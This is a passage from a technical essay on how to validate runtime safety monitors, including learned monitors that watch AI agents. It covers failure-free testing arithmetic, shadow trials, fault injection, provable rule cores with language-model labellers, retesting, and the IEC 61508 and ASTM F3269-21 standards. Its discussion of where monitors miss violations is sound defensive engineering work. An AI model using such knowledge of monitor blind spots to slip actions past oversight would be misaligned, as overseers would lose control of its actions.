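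To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 hours, a team needs about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years on one system. A hundred identical systems could accumulate those hours in 125 days, but they would all have to run the same version under realistic conditions. A faulty configuration file sent to all of them at once would also have to be counted as a single event, because the systems would not be receiving it independently. For a rate of one in a billion hours, even 10,000 systems would need 34 years.

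Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by asking how much a failure-free record reveals about the future. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, the probability of running for another t hours without failure, after T hours without one, is

T / (T + t)

After one perfect year, the chance of a second is 50 per cent, and of ten more, 9 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of one more year, the team would need 99 perfect years. An engineer who starts out more confident will calculate better odds, but much of that confidence comes from the initial belief rather than the test.

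The same limit applies to a monitor. Suppose services attempt ten violations a day and no more than one may get through every 100,000 hours. The monitor may then miss only about one violation in 42,000. To show that it meets this standard, it must catch 125,000 violations in a row, which at ten a day again takes 34 years.

The team can do better if the services rarely attempt violations. Three years without an attempt would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that attempts occur less than once a year. The monitor could then miss almost 9 per cent of them and still meet the claim. Catching 33 planted violations in a row would show that its miss rate is below that. Together, the two tests support the claim with at least 90 per cent confidence.

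This shortcut assumes that the monitor is as likely to catch a real violation as a planted one. When well-behaved services break a rule, they may be in an unusual situation that their designers overlooked, and the monitor's designers may have overlooked it too. Multiplying the two rates therefore assumes a kind of independence that, Butler and Finelli argue, no test can establish at very low failure rates.

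### Running without power to block, and injecting faults

Other kinds of evidence can supplement an ordinary test, but each leaves something unproved.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the monitor without power to block | The false block rate on real traffic | How agents respond to a block, and how many violations nobody noticed |
| Inject faults | The miss rate on violations whose correct verdict is known | Whether real violations are similar |
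| Prove a small rule-based core | Correct verdicts for every possible input to the core | Whether the inputs and the rule are correct |
| Retest after every change | Whether the new version handles the tested cases | How it handles new kinds of violation |

In a trial run where it cannot block anything, the monitor checks live actions and records its verdicts. Its mistakes harm nobody, and the team can correct any rule that would have blocked legitimate work. The trial also shows how long each verdict takes under real load.

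The trial, like a replay of recorded traces, can't show how agents would have responded to a block. It also doesn't test whether the monitor's verdicts trigger blocks, so the team still needs canary tests. To learn how agents respond, the team can let the monitor block actions in a random 1 per cent of sessions and compare these with the rest.

If the monitor is the only protection, waiting for enough real violations also means letting them take effect. A 300-day trial at ten violations a day would let through about 3,000. A team could reasonably switch on blocking much earlier for a monitor with few false blocks, as long as it doesn't use an unproven miss rate to justify removing other checks.

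Fault injection avoids the wait for violations to occur on their own, because engineers create them and already know the correct verdict. Yang and Wang use it while designing the rules, simulating sensor dropouts, constant measurement errors, bad weather and unfamiliar conditions, all within the range the car is meant to handle. Engineers then determine whether each violation comes from a fault in the network or a badly written rule.

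To test interacting services, engineers could pause one program between its check and its write while another changes the same record. When Zheng and colleagues forced this timing, a separate check just before the write gave no protection, although it had looked almost safe when other programs wrote at random moments. Engineers should also inject faults by removing events from the monitor's trace or leaving fields blank in its rule file.

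The main weakness of injected faults is that their mix may not match real use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a learned model's error rate by adding up the probabilities, in actual use, of all the inputs on which it is wrong. The same model therefore has different error rates in different settings. Suppose a monitor misses 2 per cent of violations that depend on unusual timing and 0.05 per cent of all others:

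| Share of violations that depend on timing | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1%, as in the test | 0.07% |
| 20%, as in live use | 0.44% |

The monitor's miss rate is within the 0.1 per cent limit in the test but more than four times that limit in live use. Engineers can reveal this problem by reporting a separate miss rate for each kind of violation, but each kind then needs its own large sample. They also can't test for kinds of violation that nobody has imagined.

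### Proving a small rule-based core

If a monitor's logic is small enough, engineers can prove it correct or test it completely. The state machine for "never delete the plan in use" has two states and three kinds of action for each pair of plan and endpoint, so six tests cover everything it can do. After those tests, the 3/m calculation no longer applies to this part of the monitor.

Bensalem and colleagues note that formal verification is already difficult for conventional programs of a few thousand lines, while modern neural networks have millions or billions of neurons. Engineers can at least argue that a conventional program may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues think a learned model in real use is unlikely to be free of faults, because its failures are too easy to find.

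Some systems combine a learned model with logic that engineers can prove correct. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a language model to label events and a fixed program to apply the rule. For the rule "do not ship the product until payment is confirmed", the language model marks where payment or shipping occurs in the trace. After each event, the program works out which part of the rule still has to hold. It reports a violation if shipping comes first, but once payment is confirmed, shipping is allowed.

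In one set of experiments, even small models used as labellers matched or outperformed the most capable models judging the whole trace alone. The language models working alone became less accurate when the relevant events were further apart and when there were more rules, whereas fixed logic applies a rule the same way however far apart the events are.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that the program's verdicts are sound under certain conditions, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the events are labelled correctly. If a language model labels each event correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it labels all 50 events in a trace correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. Many of the mistakes won't affect the verdict, but marking an unpaid order as paid will. The team still has to test the labeller on enough violations and check that the rule expresses what people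 want.

### Retesting after every change

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots and other AI-controlled machines, warns against assuming that evidence gathered for one configuration is still valid after a material change. For a learned monitor, such a change could be a new model, a different prompt or threshold, or an update to the agents it watches.

Frequent updates limit how much a team can learn about a monitor from live use. If the team updates the monitor every 30 days and services attempt ten violations a day, the team sees only about 300 violations per version. Even if the monitor catches them all, the team can show only that its miss rate is below 1 per cent. To reach the 2,995 violations needed to show a rate below 0.1 per cent, the team would have to update the monitor less often or add injected violations.

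A stored set of injected violations makes retesting quick, but engineers who repeatedly adjust a monitor until it passes the same tests may fit it to those cases. Using new cases for every test prevents this, but an inadequate version can still pass by chance, and this becomes more likely as the team tries more versions. A version with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 2,995 violations. If the team tries 14 such versions, each on new violations, the chance that at least one passes is 51 per cent. The team should therefore count the versions that failed and retest the chosen one on new violations.

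### What safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and programmable systems that people rely on for safety. The published edition dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. Publication is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

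Under this standard, a monitor that people rely on to prevent an accident performs a safety function and has to meet one of four safety integrity levels. Each level limits dangerous failures per demand if the system needs the function no more than once a year, and per hour if it needs the function more often. The table adds how much failure-free testing would establish each limit with 95 per cent confidence.

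| Level | Failures per demand, below | Violations caught without a miss | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free time on one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 10% | 29 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1% | 299 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 (highest) | 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

The hourly limit applies to a monitor that faces ten violations a day, so testing one system would take 34 years to establish even the lowest level. The standard therefore relies largely on how engineers specify, design, review and test software, with stricter methods at higher levels. According to IEC's summary of the software part, the third edition adds requirements on regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before.

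How assessors classify a learned monitor determines whether the third edition accepts it. The draft that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment divides the software loosely called artificial intelligence into three technology classes. The standard covers class I as it stands, but class II only with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the scope mentions only the hardware that runs the software. A large language model seems unlikely to fit class I, since engineers can't specify or verify its behaviour as the standard expects for conventional software.

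The additional requirements for class II are still in development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project summary, describes the first part of TS 22440 as covering both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026. An earlier report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers the same uses but offers guidance rather than binding requirements.

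Aviation has a standard for using a monitor to supervise a component that nobody has proved safe. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21, follows the same principle as the Simplex architecture and was written mainly for drones. It calls the supervised component a complex function and gives machine learning as an example. The monitor, the fallback and the switching mechanism must all be "assured", which means that sufficient evidence shows they meet an acceptable level of rigour. A safety assessment sets that level.

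The designer must also meet several requirements that bear directly on testing:

- Work out the situations in which the monitor can detect a problem and those in which a fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and use the system only where the two overlap.
- Measure all delays, from the sensor reading to the completed recovery.
- Check unassured data before it reaches the monitor.
- Ensure that the system detects and handles failures of the monitor and the other assured parts.

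ASTM also recommends, but does not require, that the designer specify an acceptable false alarm rate and choose the monitor's threshold to meet it. The standard sets no numerical limit on misses or false alarms.

One benefit ASTM lists is that designers can upgrade the complex function after certification with little further approval work. This is reasonable if the monitor checks physical limits that apply whatever software is flying the aircraft. It would be much harder to justify for a learned monitor that judges an agent's commands, because a new agent may write commands unlike those the monitor was tested on.

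F3269-21 does not explicitly prohibit a learned monitor, but the monitor would need the same kind of assurance as the other protective parts. Machine-learning components usually lack that assurance, which is why the standard introduces this arrangement. A designer could still use a learned model within the supervised system, for example to reject bad commands before they reach the assured monitor, but could not count it as the required protection.
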